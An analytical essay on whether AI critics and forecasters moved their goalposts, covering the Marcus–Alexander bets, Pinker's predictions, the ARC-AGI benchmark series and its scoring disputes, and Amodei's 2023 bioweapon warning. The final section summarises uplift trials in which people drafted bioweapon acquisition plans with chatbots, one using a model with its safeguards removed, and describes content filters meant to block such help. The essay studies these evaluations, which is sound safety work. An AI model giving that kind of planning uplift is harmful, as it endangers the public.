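Scott Alexander responded in June 2022 with *My Bet*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He described a cycle in which a company shows off a new AI and somebody, "usually Gary Marcus", finds trivial tasks that it fails and says they require true intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, and the critics find slightly harder ones. Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine of the questions GPT-2 had failed and six that the original GPT-3 had failed. He also tried his own similar questions, to check that OpenAI had not just fed Marcus's examples to the program. Both sets of failed questions had been published long before this re-test, so Marcus had not written the second set in response to its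 results.

| Questions | Who re-tested, and when | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 that GPT-2 failed | Alexander, June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | 5 to 7 |
| 6 that the first GPT-3 failed | Alexander, June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | 4.5 |
| 80 from the full second set | Davis and Marcus, June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | 40 |
| The 15 that Alexander used | A LessWrong user, 2023 | GPT-4 | 15 |

Alexander exaggerated when he wrote that each of Marcus's examples "gets corrected within a year or two, in the next GPT model". By his own grading, between two and four of the first nine were still wrong after two and a half years. He reasonably excused some of these errors. For example, GPT-3 wrote that someone from Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluent Spanish, and Alexander pointed out that Americans talking to each other in English don't say that they speak fluent English. When he asked for the person's most likely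 first language, GPT-3 answered correctly.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that Alexander had tried only questions the old model got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not decline. Some answers had become worse. For example, when two of six frogs leave a log and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered in 2020 that seven remain, but in 2022 it answered five. Across the full set, the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%.

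Their objection matters because GPT-3's answers vary from one run to the next. If Alexander re-ran six of its failures on a model that had not improved and had a 45% chance of answering each question correctly, the model would still get 2.7 right on average. His result of 4.5 is higher, but six questions are too few to prove much.

The full set has weaknesses too. A five-point rise on so few questions could be luck. Davis and Marcus marked strictly, failing an otherwise sensible answer because it suggested that a diner without a spoon ask for a fork to eat soup. They acknowledged that the new model was much less likely to give bizarre answers, an improvement mostly not reflected in their pass rate. They had also deliberately chosen hard questions, leaving out those that a game running on GPT-3 answered sensibly, so neither percentage measures how often GPT-3 went wrong in ordinary use.

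*gpt 4 solves gary marcus induced flubs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that GPT-4 got a perfect score. This raised a different suspicion, that the questions had been in GPT-4's training data, since they had been on the internet for years. One reader tried altered versions of a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Another noted that the posts by Marcus and Alexander contained GPT-3's mistakes, not better answers, so copying them would not have helped. OpenAI could still have trained the model on corrected versions, but nobody produced evidence that it had.

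### Whether size cures the errors

In a second post at Astral Codex Ten, Alexander begins his case for scaling by comparing language models with the human brain. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about a hundred billion, while the brain has a hundred trillion, by an estimate he calls irresponsible. GPT-2, at 100,000 times smaller than the brain, could reason a little, and GPT-3, at 1,000 times smaller, could reason noticeably better. Alexander could not see how anyone could conclude from this that a brain-sized model would fail.

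Alexander also doubted that silly mistakes reveal a missing faculty. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%, and nobody thinks that five-year-olds lack a part of the brain that adults have. In his view, people reason by matching patterns, and what we call a model of the world is a very deep pattern. The argument shows that early failures do not rule out later success, but not that success will come. Alexander acknowledged this, and put himself "close to 50-50" on his theory of how the brain reasons.

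In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted that the programs had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, but he saw "zero qualitative change". He argued that they had more word sequences to draw on but still had no model of the physical and social world, so anyone could break them with a little effort. Fixing particular examples, in his view, did not change this. He wrote that "the overall goalposts have remained the same" and that they were all in *Rebooting AI*, the book he and Davis sent to press before they had heard of GPT-2.

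Alexander accepted part of this. He imagined a new version of ELIZA, a crude chatbot from the 1960s, that no longer says hello in the middle of a conversation. Fixing that blunder would not make ELIZA intelligent, and a critic who had complained about it could reasonably remain doubtful. But if a wrong total of trophies is evidence that a program has no model of the world, a right total must be at least weak evidence that it has one. Marcus used the failures of 2020 to support his diagnosis, but when the newer models passed, he did not say it had become any less likely.

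Marcus offered to bet that, if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, they would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. He made the offer on the assumption that GPT-4 would have basically the same design as GPT-3, with more data. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. The bet could not distinguish between the two men's views because its terms did not include a failure rate. A program that got only 1% of questions wrong would still fail about ten times in a thousand questions.

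Alexander stated five beliefs with probabilities. He was 97% sure that before 2030 someone would release a language model that Marcus admitted was significantly better than those of 2022. Marcus nearly settled this in March 2023, when he wrote that there was "zero doubt" that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3, though he complained in the same message that it could not understand the word "third". GPT-4 had miscounted words and letters, which readers blamed on its processing text in chunks instead of letter by letter. Alexander was 66% sure that before 2030 there would be a model that made few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning.

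Alexander's other three beliefs concerned AGI. He was 90% sure that it would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, and 66% sure that it would also do without the neurosymbolic parts that Marcus recommends, which combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. But he put the chance of AGI arriving without another paradigm shift at only 40%, so although he defended scaling against Marcus, he thought that scaling with a few additions would probably not be enough.

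Later progress came partly from size and partly from other things, so Marcus and Alexander can each claim support. The newer GPT-3 that Alexander tested had been given extra training to make it better behaved, so its improvement can't be credited to size alone. Early in 2025, Marcus found that the free version of ChatGPT left several states out of a table of all fifty US states. OpenAI's o1, which was already on sale, listed them all. o1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

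That July, in what appear to be his own comments at Astral Codex Ten, Marcus said his main claim in 2022 had been that "pure scaling of training data would not solve hallucinations and reasoning". This is a fair summary, since he had written that a big network *alone* would not acquire a theory of the world. It is also convenient for him, because it omits his recommendation to add symbols, and o1 added more training instead. He did not move his goalposts after the GPT-3 re-tests, but under the standard he had set, solving his published questions would never have counted as success.

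### Alexander's hundred-dollar bet on pictures

Alexander did make a bet about images. In 2022 OpenAI's picture generator DALL-E 2 had trouble with compositionality, the ability to combine parts as a description specifies. When he asked for a fox wearing lipstick in an astronaut's arms, the lipstick ended up on the astronaut. Alexander expected such problems to disappear "with a few months of future research". A reader called Vitor replied that the problems showed DALL-E 2 lacked an internal model of the world, and offered to bet.

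Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of the bet between Alexander and Vitor. On 1 June 2025 they would give five descriptions to the best image generator of Alexander's choice, with ten attempts at each. One description asked for a stained-glass library scene in which a raven perches on a woman's shoulder and holds a key. Vitor would pay Alexander $100 if, for three of the five descriptions, at least one attempt was right in every detail. Otherwise Alexander would pay Vitor. The writer Gwern would settle any dispute.

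Allowing ten attempts at each description makes the test much easier. A generator that gets only one picture in ten right has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing at least one good picture in ten attempts. It would then pass three or more of the five descriptions about 77% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time with a single attempt at each. In a comment under a post by Marcus (2022), someone who appears to be Vitor makes the same complaint about the rule but adds that they would not pull out of the bet over it.

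Three months into the bet, Alexander announced victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen did not generate people, so he had substituted robots, and he counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct. His readers protested, and Edwin Chen, whose company Surge evaluates AI output, gave the pictures to his professional labellers, who passed only the cat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, and the robot hardly looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

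In January 2024 Surge scored DALL-E 3 at two out of five. On 1 June 2025 the image generator in ChatGPT 4o got all five right on the first try, so the generous rule no longer mattered. Gwern ruled for Alexander and Vitor conceded. But Vitor objected that Alexander had adjusted the terms, claimed victory, retracted the claim and claimed victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander apologised in *Open Thread 390* and wrote that Vitor was right.

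Alexander won the bet, but the forecasts that led to it were wrong. He had predicted that the problems would disappear in a few months, and they did not. He had also guessed that within "a year or two" OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was larger but otherwise much the same, and that it could solve all of them. DALL-E 3 came out within that time but failed three of the five. His post claiming victory reports that score and quotes the first forecast, but does not say that either forecast was wrong.

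In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that the win showed what Alexander said it did. The post opens by describing a bet that AI would "master image compositionality", but the bet's terms covered five descriptions. Marcus asked the same program for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. It failed four times in a row.

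Marcus is right about the word "master". In September 2022 Alexander was careful not to claim that Imagen had fully mastered compositionality, but in 2025 he dropped that caution in his opening sentence. Further down, though, he showed ChatGPT failing on a harder picture of his own, in which a fox reads a newspaper headlined "I WON MY THREE YEAR AI BET". He compared the failure to a person trying to remember long instructions after hearing them once. Marcus also objected that the five descriptions had been public for three years and could have entered the training data. This objection is weaker, because Alexander and his readers got good results with new descriptions of similar difficulty.

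### Seven out of seven?

Marcus made seven short predictions for 2024 and later scored them "7/7 correct". He asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, for a critique, and Habryka scored them 3.25 out of 7.

| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's mark | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | More than 20, from over ten companies |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | No GPT-5, but OpenAI announced the reasoning models o1 and o3 |
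| Price wars | 1 | Much undercutting, though the best models stayed expensive |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage) for anyone | 0.8 | Competition was strong, but the leading companies stayed the same |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | None appeared |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Companies rushed to try AI; how many would keep it was unclear |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 | The chipmaker Nvidia made enormous profits; the leading laboratories spent more than they earned |

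Marcus called the critique uncharitable, and his complaint has merit on GPT-5. At the start of 2024, a prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 appearing before January 2025 at 76%. Marcus predicted that it would not, named GPT-5 as his yardstick, and was right. Habryka gave Marcus no credit for this because he thought the reasoning models were a bigger advance than GPT-5 would have been. It would have been fairer to score the prediction in two parts, as right about GPT-5 and probably wrong about "no massive advance".

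Even so, seven out of seven is wrong, because Marcus conceded in his reply that 7–10 models "was an underestimate". Several of the other items are too vague for anyone to score. "Modest lasting adoption" could mean that few companies adopt AI and keep it, or that many adopt it and few keep it. Habryka allowed that a different judge might reach four, or at a stretch five. Marcus did not move the goalposts, since he left the predictions as he wrote them, but he marked his own vague wording generously, as most people would.

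### Marcus's open bets in late 2026

In his oldest challenge, from 2014, Marcus asked for a program that could watch any television show or online video and answer questions about it, such as why the drug dealer Walter White considered having his partner killed. In July 2025 he said that "of course" nobody had met the challenge. Readers replied that YouTube already had a button for asking Google's Gemini questions about a video. One of them pointed out, though, that fans have discussed Walter White's motives at such length online that a program could answer without watching anything. A fair test would need a new show that nobody has written about.

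In 2022, Marcus and Davis also offered Elon Musk a bet on AGI. Forecasters on the website Metaculus thought Musk would probably win, but he had not accepted the bet when Alexander wrote about it.

Two of Marcus's commitments run to the end of 2027. In one, made in his reply to Alexander's victory post, he predicted that counterexamples to AI's grasp of compositionality would still be easy to find then, "because of limitations inherent in LLMs" (large language models). He didn't define "easy", but he said that in 2025 he needed less than an hour to find half a dozen failures that a teenager would notice. Anyone can repeat that exercise on the best generators of December 2027, and Marcus will have been wrong if a determined critic needs days to find half a dozen such failures.

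The other is a bet that, according to a reader of Alexander's blog, involves feats such as writing a Pulitzer-worthy book or an Oscar-worthy screenplay, or making a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery. The reader said in 2025 that everyone agreed nobody had won it yet. A year later that is less clear for discoveries, since Alexander reports that an internal OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, but the result is surely of that calibre. The literary feats depend much more on the judges' taste.

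These demands are much harder than counting trophies, but the difference doesn't prove that Marcus moved the goalposts. He proposed the trophy questions to reveal a defect and never said that answering them would amount to AGI. Readers of the GPT-4 re-test had a better complaint. One argued that if some kinds of problem will always be hard for language models, somebody should be able to write a test that successive models keep failing. Another asked Marcus for questions that would make GPT-4 look stupid and would mostly still work on GPT-5.

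### What Pinker predicted, and what he only argued

Pinker joined the debate in 2022 with a letter that Scott Aaronson published on his blog. He separated the scientific question of whether people use language the way GPT-3 does from the engineering question. Pinker thought people don't, because GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of training, about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children do well after three years. On the scientific question, he saw Marcus and Davis's puzzles as tests of a hypothesis and thought it was a mistake to rely entirely on one benchmark.

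Alexander argued that each scaled-up GPT would avoid the blunders Marcus and Davis had found in the one before. Pinker's response was "Perhaps, though I doubt it," and he gave the same reason as Marcus and Davis, that GPT lacked a world model. His hedged prediction about scaling proved wrong within a year for the fifteen questions in Alexander's post.

Pinker also said that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles or legal briefs, except as a demonstration. He said this was because the program had no way to represent anyone's intentions. People now use its successors for all three jobs, so either the successors have something like that ability or the jobs do not require it.

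In the rest of the letter, Pinker called the idea of general intelligence meaningless. He defined intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment, which implies as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He therefore expected no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets". He also wrote that even if larger models avoided the blunders, this would not show that they were approaching AGI. He made this conceptual argument in the same letter as his failed prediction, so he is not retreating from the prediction when he repeats the argument today. He also admitted in the letter that such networks had already refuted his intuitions about what they could do.

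Alexander therefore overstated his case in October 2026 when he charged that Pinker found it implausible at each stage that AI would get more intelligent. Someone who expects better and better gadgets expects progress. Pinker's 2023 doubt about exponential improvement is also weak evidence for the charge. Alexander responds to it with a chart of AI's steep progress since then, but whether growth is exponential depends on what is measured, and Pinker did not specify that in the words Alexander quotes.

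Alexander and Pinker are closer on the concept of intelligence than their tone suggests. Alexander's argument needs only the common-sense observation that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He supports it with studies that find a general factor of ability in rats and primates as well as people, and with the fact that the AI models best at one intellectual task tend to be best at others. Pinker had accepted such a factor in people in 2022, comparing it to horsepower, which is a meaningful measure of a car but does not explain how the car moves.

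The measure is enough for Alexander's purpose because, if scores on many tasks keep rising together, AI can pass the human level whether or not a single mechanism is responsible. But the measure does not show how far scores will rise. Alexander says there is no compelling argument for placing the ceiling at any particular height, so it could be not far above today's models or far above people.

The letters of 2026 began in September, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined because, he said, debates reward put-downs and crowd-pleasing, and he suggested bets about "verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion". Alexander agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth, but accused Pinker of writing dishonourably about AI risk. In November Pinker answered at length, starting with the dates in *AI 2027*. Pinker's suggestion is good, but a bet needs a question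 to which the two men expect different answers. They had one in 2022, when they disagreed about whether the next GPT would repeat the last one's blunders. A bet could not settle whether "general intelligence" means anything, because the two could agree on every future test score and still disagree about that.

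## ARC-AGI: a test of reasoning replaced twice

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, tried to define general intelligence in a way that a test could measure. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one becomes more skilled at tasks nobody prepared it for.

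Chollet thought skill alone was poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can "buy" any amount of it with training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used general intelligence to learn the game, while a chess program may owe all its skill to its programmers. He answered complaints about the AI effect the same way, arguing that critics were right to deny that chess programs were intelligent, because the intelligence belonged to the people who wrote them. He concluded that a task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is itself to acquire a broad range of new skills.

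### How the puzzles work

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI) as a task of that kind. Each puzzle consists of coloured grids of at most 30 by 30 squares. The solver sees about three examples of a grid before and after a change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every square of the answer must be right, and Chollet allowed three attempts.

In one of his examples, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. A simplified version fits into a single row of eight squares. In the first pair, red starts in square 1, blue is in square 6, and red ends up in square 5. In the second pair, red starts in square 8, blue is in square 5, and red ends up in square 6. Moving towards blue until they touch fits both pairs, whereas moving four squares to the right fits only the first. If a new row has red in square 2 and blue in square 4, the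 answer is to put red in square 3.

People find this easy because they already understand objects and contact. Chollet tried to limit the puzzles to knowledge that psychologists think people are born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He left out words and even arrows. Each puzzle has its own rule, which makes the test hard to prepare for. Chollet also kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not design a program around them.

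### o3 passes the first version

Language models did badly on ARC for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, which runs contests on the puzzles. Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that even children could do the puzzles. He doubted that scaled-up language models would solve ARC, though he called it an empirical question.

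Six months later, on 20 December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles. It generated six answers to each puzzle, at about $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 answers to each, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 a puzzle, whereas a person would do one for about $5. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, which the rules allowed because Chollet had assumed in 2019 that every test-taker would have them.

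Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". He also wrote that passing the test "does not equate to achieving AGI", a point he said ARC Prize had repeated dozens of times that year. His 2019 paper is better evidence that he already held this view, because it describes general intelligence as a spectrum rather than something a system either has or lacks.

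He then wrote that people will know AGI has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". He expected the next version of the test to show that such tasks still existed, with o3 possibly scoring under 30% and a smart person over 95%.

### The two successors

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | November 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
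| Format | Grid puzzles | Harder grid puzzles | Games without instructions |
| Early scores | GPT-3: 0% (2020) | o3: 3% (May 2025) | Leading models: under 1% (March 2026) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% with an adapted set-up, 70.3% with the standard one |

The 3% comes from a paper on ARC-AGI-2 that Chollet and colleagues published in May 2025. By then OpenAI had released a different version of o3 from the one ARC Prize tested in December, so the score is not an exact check of Chollet's forecast. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize reported scores of 37.6% for the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 24% for the winner of its contest, which limits computing costs.

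ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing it, explains that even a carefully built set of fixed puzzles can become vulnerable to overfitting as developers train their models for that test. One of the new games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so they have to discover them by trial and error.

The score depends on both whether a player finishes and how many actions the player needs. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished. People can solve all the games. The blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports that, weeks after the launch, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

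### One model, two scores

By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. OpenAI objected because the official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after each action, The Decoder reported in August. ARC Prize replied that it used the same set-up for every company to make the comparison fair.

In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two set-ups and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted one, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and summaries replace the older parts of a long session. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in the adapted one. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the adapted set-up.

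TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Astra's like-for-like score is 62.7%, still eight times Sol's.

Both set-ups are defensible. The standard one allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapted one is closer to the conditions under which the public played, because a person playing the games remembers why they made the last move. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up too. No model had done so by November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the same model at 97.72%, apparently from an adapted set-up.

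This dispute nearly reverses the usual accusation, because ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's complaint by adding an easier condition. It kept the old condition alongside the new one, under a separate label.

### How Chollet's forecasts changed

Chollet had once said that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the field into language models. He gave no criterion for checking this claim, and it is hard to reconcile with his later praise for o3, an OpenAI language model. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the remark in October 2026, so readers could easily mistake it for Chollet's view after Astra.

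There is more support for his claim about scaling. According to The Decoder, he pointed out in 2025 that GPT-4.5 scored only about 10% on the original puzzles, despite being far larger than earlier models. He attributed o3's success to a new method, in which the model searches through possible chains of reasoning as it works on a puzzle. That fits his earlier view that the best route to AGI was a neural network guiding a search through programs. But he conceded that he could only speculate about how o3 worked, and he listed two ways it differed from what he had imagined.

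After Astra's results, he announced that he was bringing his AGI forecast forward because progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports this but gives neither the old date nor the new one.

Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI to need many more actions than people, even when it won. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize reported that its expectation had been wrong.

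### Whether the replacements were fair

The strongest evidence for the charge is a remark Chollet made in January 2025, which Willison reprinted on his blog. Chollet wrote that ARC-AGI-1 had been "the simplest, most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible" (fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). He added that passing it showed that a system had more than zero fluid intelligence, but showed rather little about how close the system was to human intelligence. In 2019 he had argued that ARC allowed fair comparisons of general intelligence between AI systems and people. If so, o3's score of 87.5% should show a good deal about how close it was to human intelligence.

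This was a small retreat, and Chollet should have acknowledged it. But he had a reason to think less of the test. In his December post, he noted that programs that simply tried large numbers of possible rules had solved up to half the puzzles years earlier.

According to ARC Prize's launch announcement of June 2024, a solution would, at a minimum, create a new kind of programming, in which programs generalise perfectly and reliably. That was more than Chollet had promised, and nothing like it followed from o3's success. But the promise was apparently Knoop's, so it doesn't show that Chollet changed his own criterion.

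The new tests themselves are easier to defend. Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in 2022, when the best language models scored close to zero on the first version. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes ARC-AGI-2 sound like a response to o3 by describing it as sharpened against systems that had used computing power to beat the first version. ARC Prize had also begun ARC-AGI-3 by December 2024, before it released ARC-AGI-2.

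Starting work on a new test early does not rule out moving the goalposts, since a critic could prepare a series of tests in advance and never concede that AI had succeeded. It also matters whether the definition stayed the same and whether a high score changed the critic's mind. ARC Prize now defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is Chollet's 2019 definition applied to the range of human skills. Chollet treated both o3 and Astra as reasons to expect AGI sooner or to think more highly of AI's abilities.

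Chollet would have been moving the goalposts if he had written in 2019 that 85% on ARC would prove general intelligence, and then changed his definition after o3 to require a body as well.

ARC Prize's stated reason for replacing its tests has changed somewhat. In 2019 Chollet wrote that the test should evolve as scientists learned more about the knowledge people are born with. ARC Prize now says that its benchmarks must advance as AI does. The newer reason follows from his original rules, which required that developers neither know the tasks in advance nor be able to achieve a good score with unlimited training data. Once companies train models on thousands of similar puzzles, the old test no longer meets those rules.

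### What the scores leave open

A replacement test can be fair and still measure the wrong thing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that the ARC-AGI series may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it.

Chollet said in 2019 that a good benchmark should be checked against success at real tasks. Astra's launch allows a rough check of this kind, with mixed results. Its score on ARC-AGI-3 was eight times Sol's, yet the testing company Artificial Analysis gave both models 61 points on an index covering knowledge, code and reading. Astra ranked clearly first on another index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 benchmarks. The gain on ARC-AGI-3 was real, but this evidence suggests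 it is a poor guide to how much better a model will be at ordinary work.

*PotARCin* (2026) addresses the same worry about construct validity by returning to ARC-AGI-1 rather than building harder puzzles. It tests whether a model that has worked out a rule can use it in closely related problems. A model that got the original answer by a shortcut should have trouble with the variations. Checks like this would have been useful before anyone replaced the test, because they can show whether a high score was deserved.

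Gary Marcus also thought the important question about Astra was how robust its abilities are. ARC Prize had found that Astra kept track of the games in its own compact notation, which recorded where objects were and which actions to take in what order. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily vindicating", since he had campaigned for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade. He also wrote that success on ARC-AGI was not proof of AGI, "despite the name of the task". His complaint about the name is fair, because an organisation that puts AGI in the name of its test can expect people to think that a perfect score means AGI.

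### Can the replacements go on forever?

Chollet has a good record, but his criterion has the weakness that no number of passed tests can show that AGI has arrived, because somebody might still think of another task that is easy for people and hard for AI. One such task is enough to show that AGI has not arrived. The project team made this point when it previewed ARC-AGI-3, writing that as long as the gap between people and AI remains, "we do not have AGI" (quoted in The Decoder).

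Chollet's 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, unintentionally makes the problem worse by arguing that human intelligence is itself highly specialised. People are good at finding short routes on a flat map, for example, but not in four dimensions. A machine with different specialities might surpass people at almost everything and still fail at some small task that suits human brains, in which case it would not count as AGI under Chollet's criterion.

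The requirement that new tasks be easy for ordinary people makes each replacement harder to produce. The time AI took to reach 85%, the score ARC Prize set for its grand prize, is some evidence of how hard this has become. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 passed that mark after five years. AI took less than fifteen months on ARC-AGI-2 and just over five months on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted set-up. The shorter times may mean that such tasks are running out, or just that AI companies now work harder on ARC Prize's tests.

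A limit on the search would make the criterion usable. ARC Prize could, for example, commit to accepting that AGI has arrived if a year of paid work by outside designers produces no task that 95% of ordinary people can do and the best model cannot. It would also have to say in advance which set-up counts, since in November 2026 the answer for ARC-AGI-3 still depended on the set-up.

The next test may abandon the easy-for-humans criterion. ARC Prize has said it is exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) already describes ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. Hardly any ordinary people can build a better AI model, so failing to build one would not show that an AI is less capable than they are. ARC Prize may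 have good reasons to measure that ability. But if it cites such a failure as proof that AGI has not arrived, without saying whether the easy-for-humans criterion has been met, the accusation of moving the goalposts will be right.

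## Warnings that AI would help make biological weapons

Risk advocates have also named criteria and dates that other people can check. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave one of the clearest warnings when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. His company had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon is not on Google or in textbooks, and the models of 2023 could supply part of it, but only "incompletely and unreliably". In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he extrapolated to the systems he expected in two to three years and saw a "substantial risk" that they could fill in "all the missing pieces".

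Amodei's window of two to three years ran from July 2025 to July 2026. His forecast applied only "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He wrote that AI could greatly widen the range of people with the technical capability for a large-scale biological attack, but he did not predict that anyone would carry one out.

The condition about guardrails was soon left out. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes a version of the sentence that omits it and contains the phrase "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported a prediction that malicious actors could use AI to help develop bioweapons within two or three years. The prediction was only that this could happen, but a reader could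 easily come away expecting attacks by 2026.

In biology, the critics' familiar charge is that warnings always place AI-assisted bioweapons two or three years away. The charge would hold against Amodei if his prediction had failed to come true by its date and he had then quietly named a later one. Whether it failed depends on what the models of 2025 and 2026 could do, which several groups have tried to measure.

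### Tests on paper

The research institute RAND had reason to take the warning seriously, since its head, Jason Matheny, had raised similar concerns with the Senate in March 2023. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked volunteers to play attackers and write a plan. According to Walsh's review in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), there were 15 teams of three, all with internet access. For each of four scenarios, two teams also had a chatbot, each a different one. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

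OpenAI published a similar test of GPT-4 that January, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. It compared people who had GPT-4 and the internet with people who had only the internet. Researchers call the improvement people get from AI help "uplift". On a ten-point scale of accuracy, the uplift was 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) calls this "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive.

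Neither result contradicts Amodei, who had said the 2023 models showed only the first signs of risk. The trial Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is more relevant to his forecast. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only the internet, while another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave the internet group's plans 25% on average and the Opus 4 group's plans 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. People who used the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%. According to Anthropic's system card, the technical report it published with the models, every participant still made critical mistakes.

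Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the safeguards are meant to make the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and to stop people from stealing it. They include automatic filters that scan users' messages and the model's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous information.

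### What "cannot rule out" means

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company "could no longer confidently rule out" that Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education who tried to make a biological weapon. Anthropic did not say that the model could help a novice make one.

Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, in which failure shows that a model is too weak to be dangerous in the way the test examines. A model that passes may still be harmless, so Anthropic needs a harder rule-in test, usually involving a trial with people, to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

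Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was within the range Anthropic considered acceptable, which went up to 2.8 times, but the company judged it too close to the limit to be reassuring. That was reasonable with such small groups. Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way, and at the extremes of those margins the uplift would be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3 times.

Anthropic's upper line is harder to defend, because no result could have reached it with that control group. Anthropic associated significant additional risk with an uplift of at least 5 times or a raw gain of at least 0.8. The control group, which used the internet, averaged 25%, so even if everyone using Claude had written a perfect plan, the uplift would have been 4 times and the raw gain 0.75.

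Opus 4's results on other tests were mixed. It scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of danger, and 0.72 on another. But it beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of Anthropic's threshold of 27.

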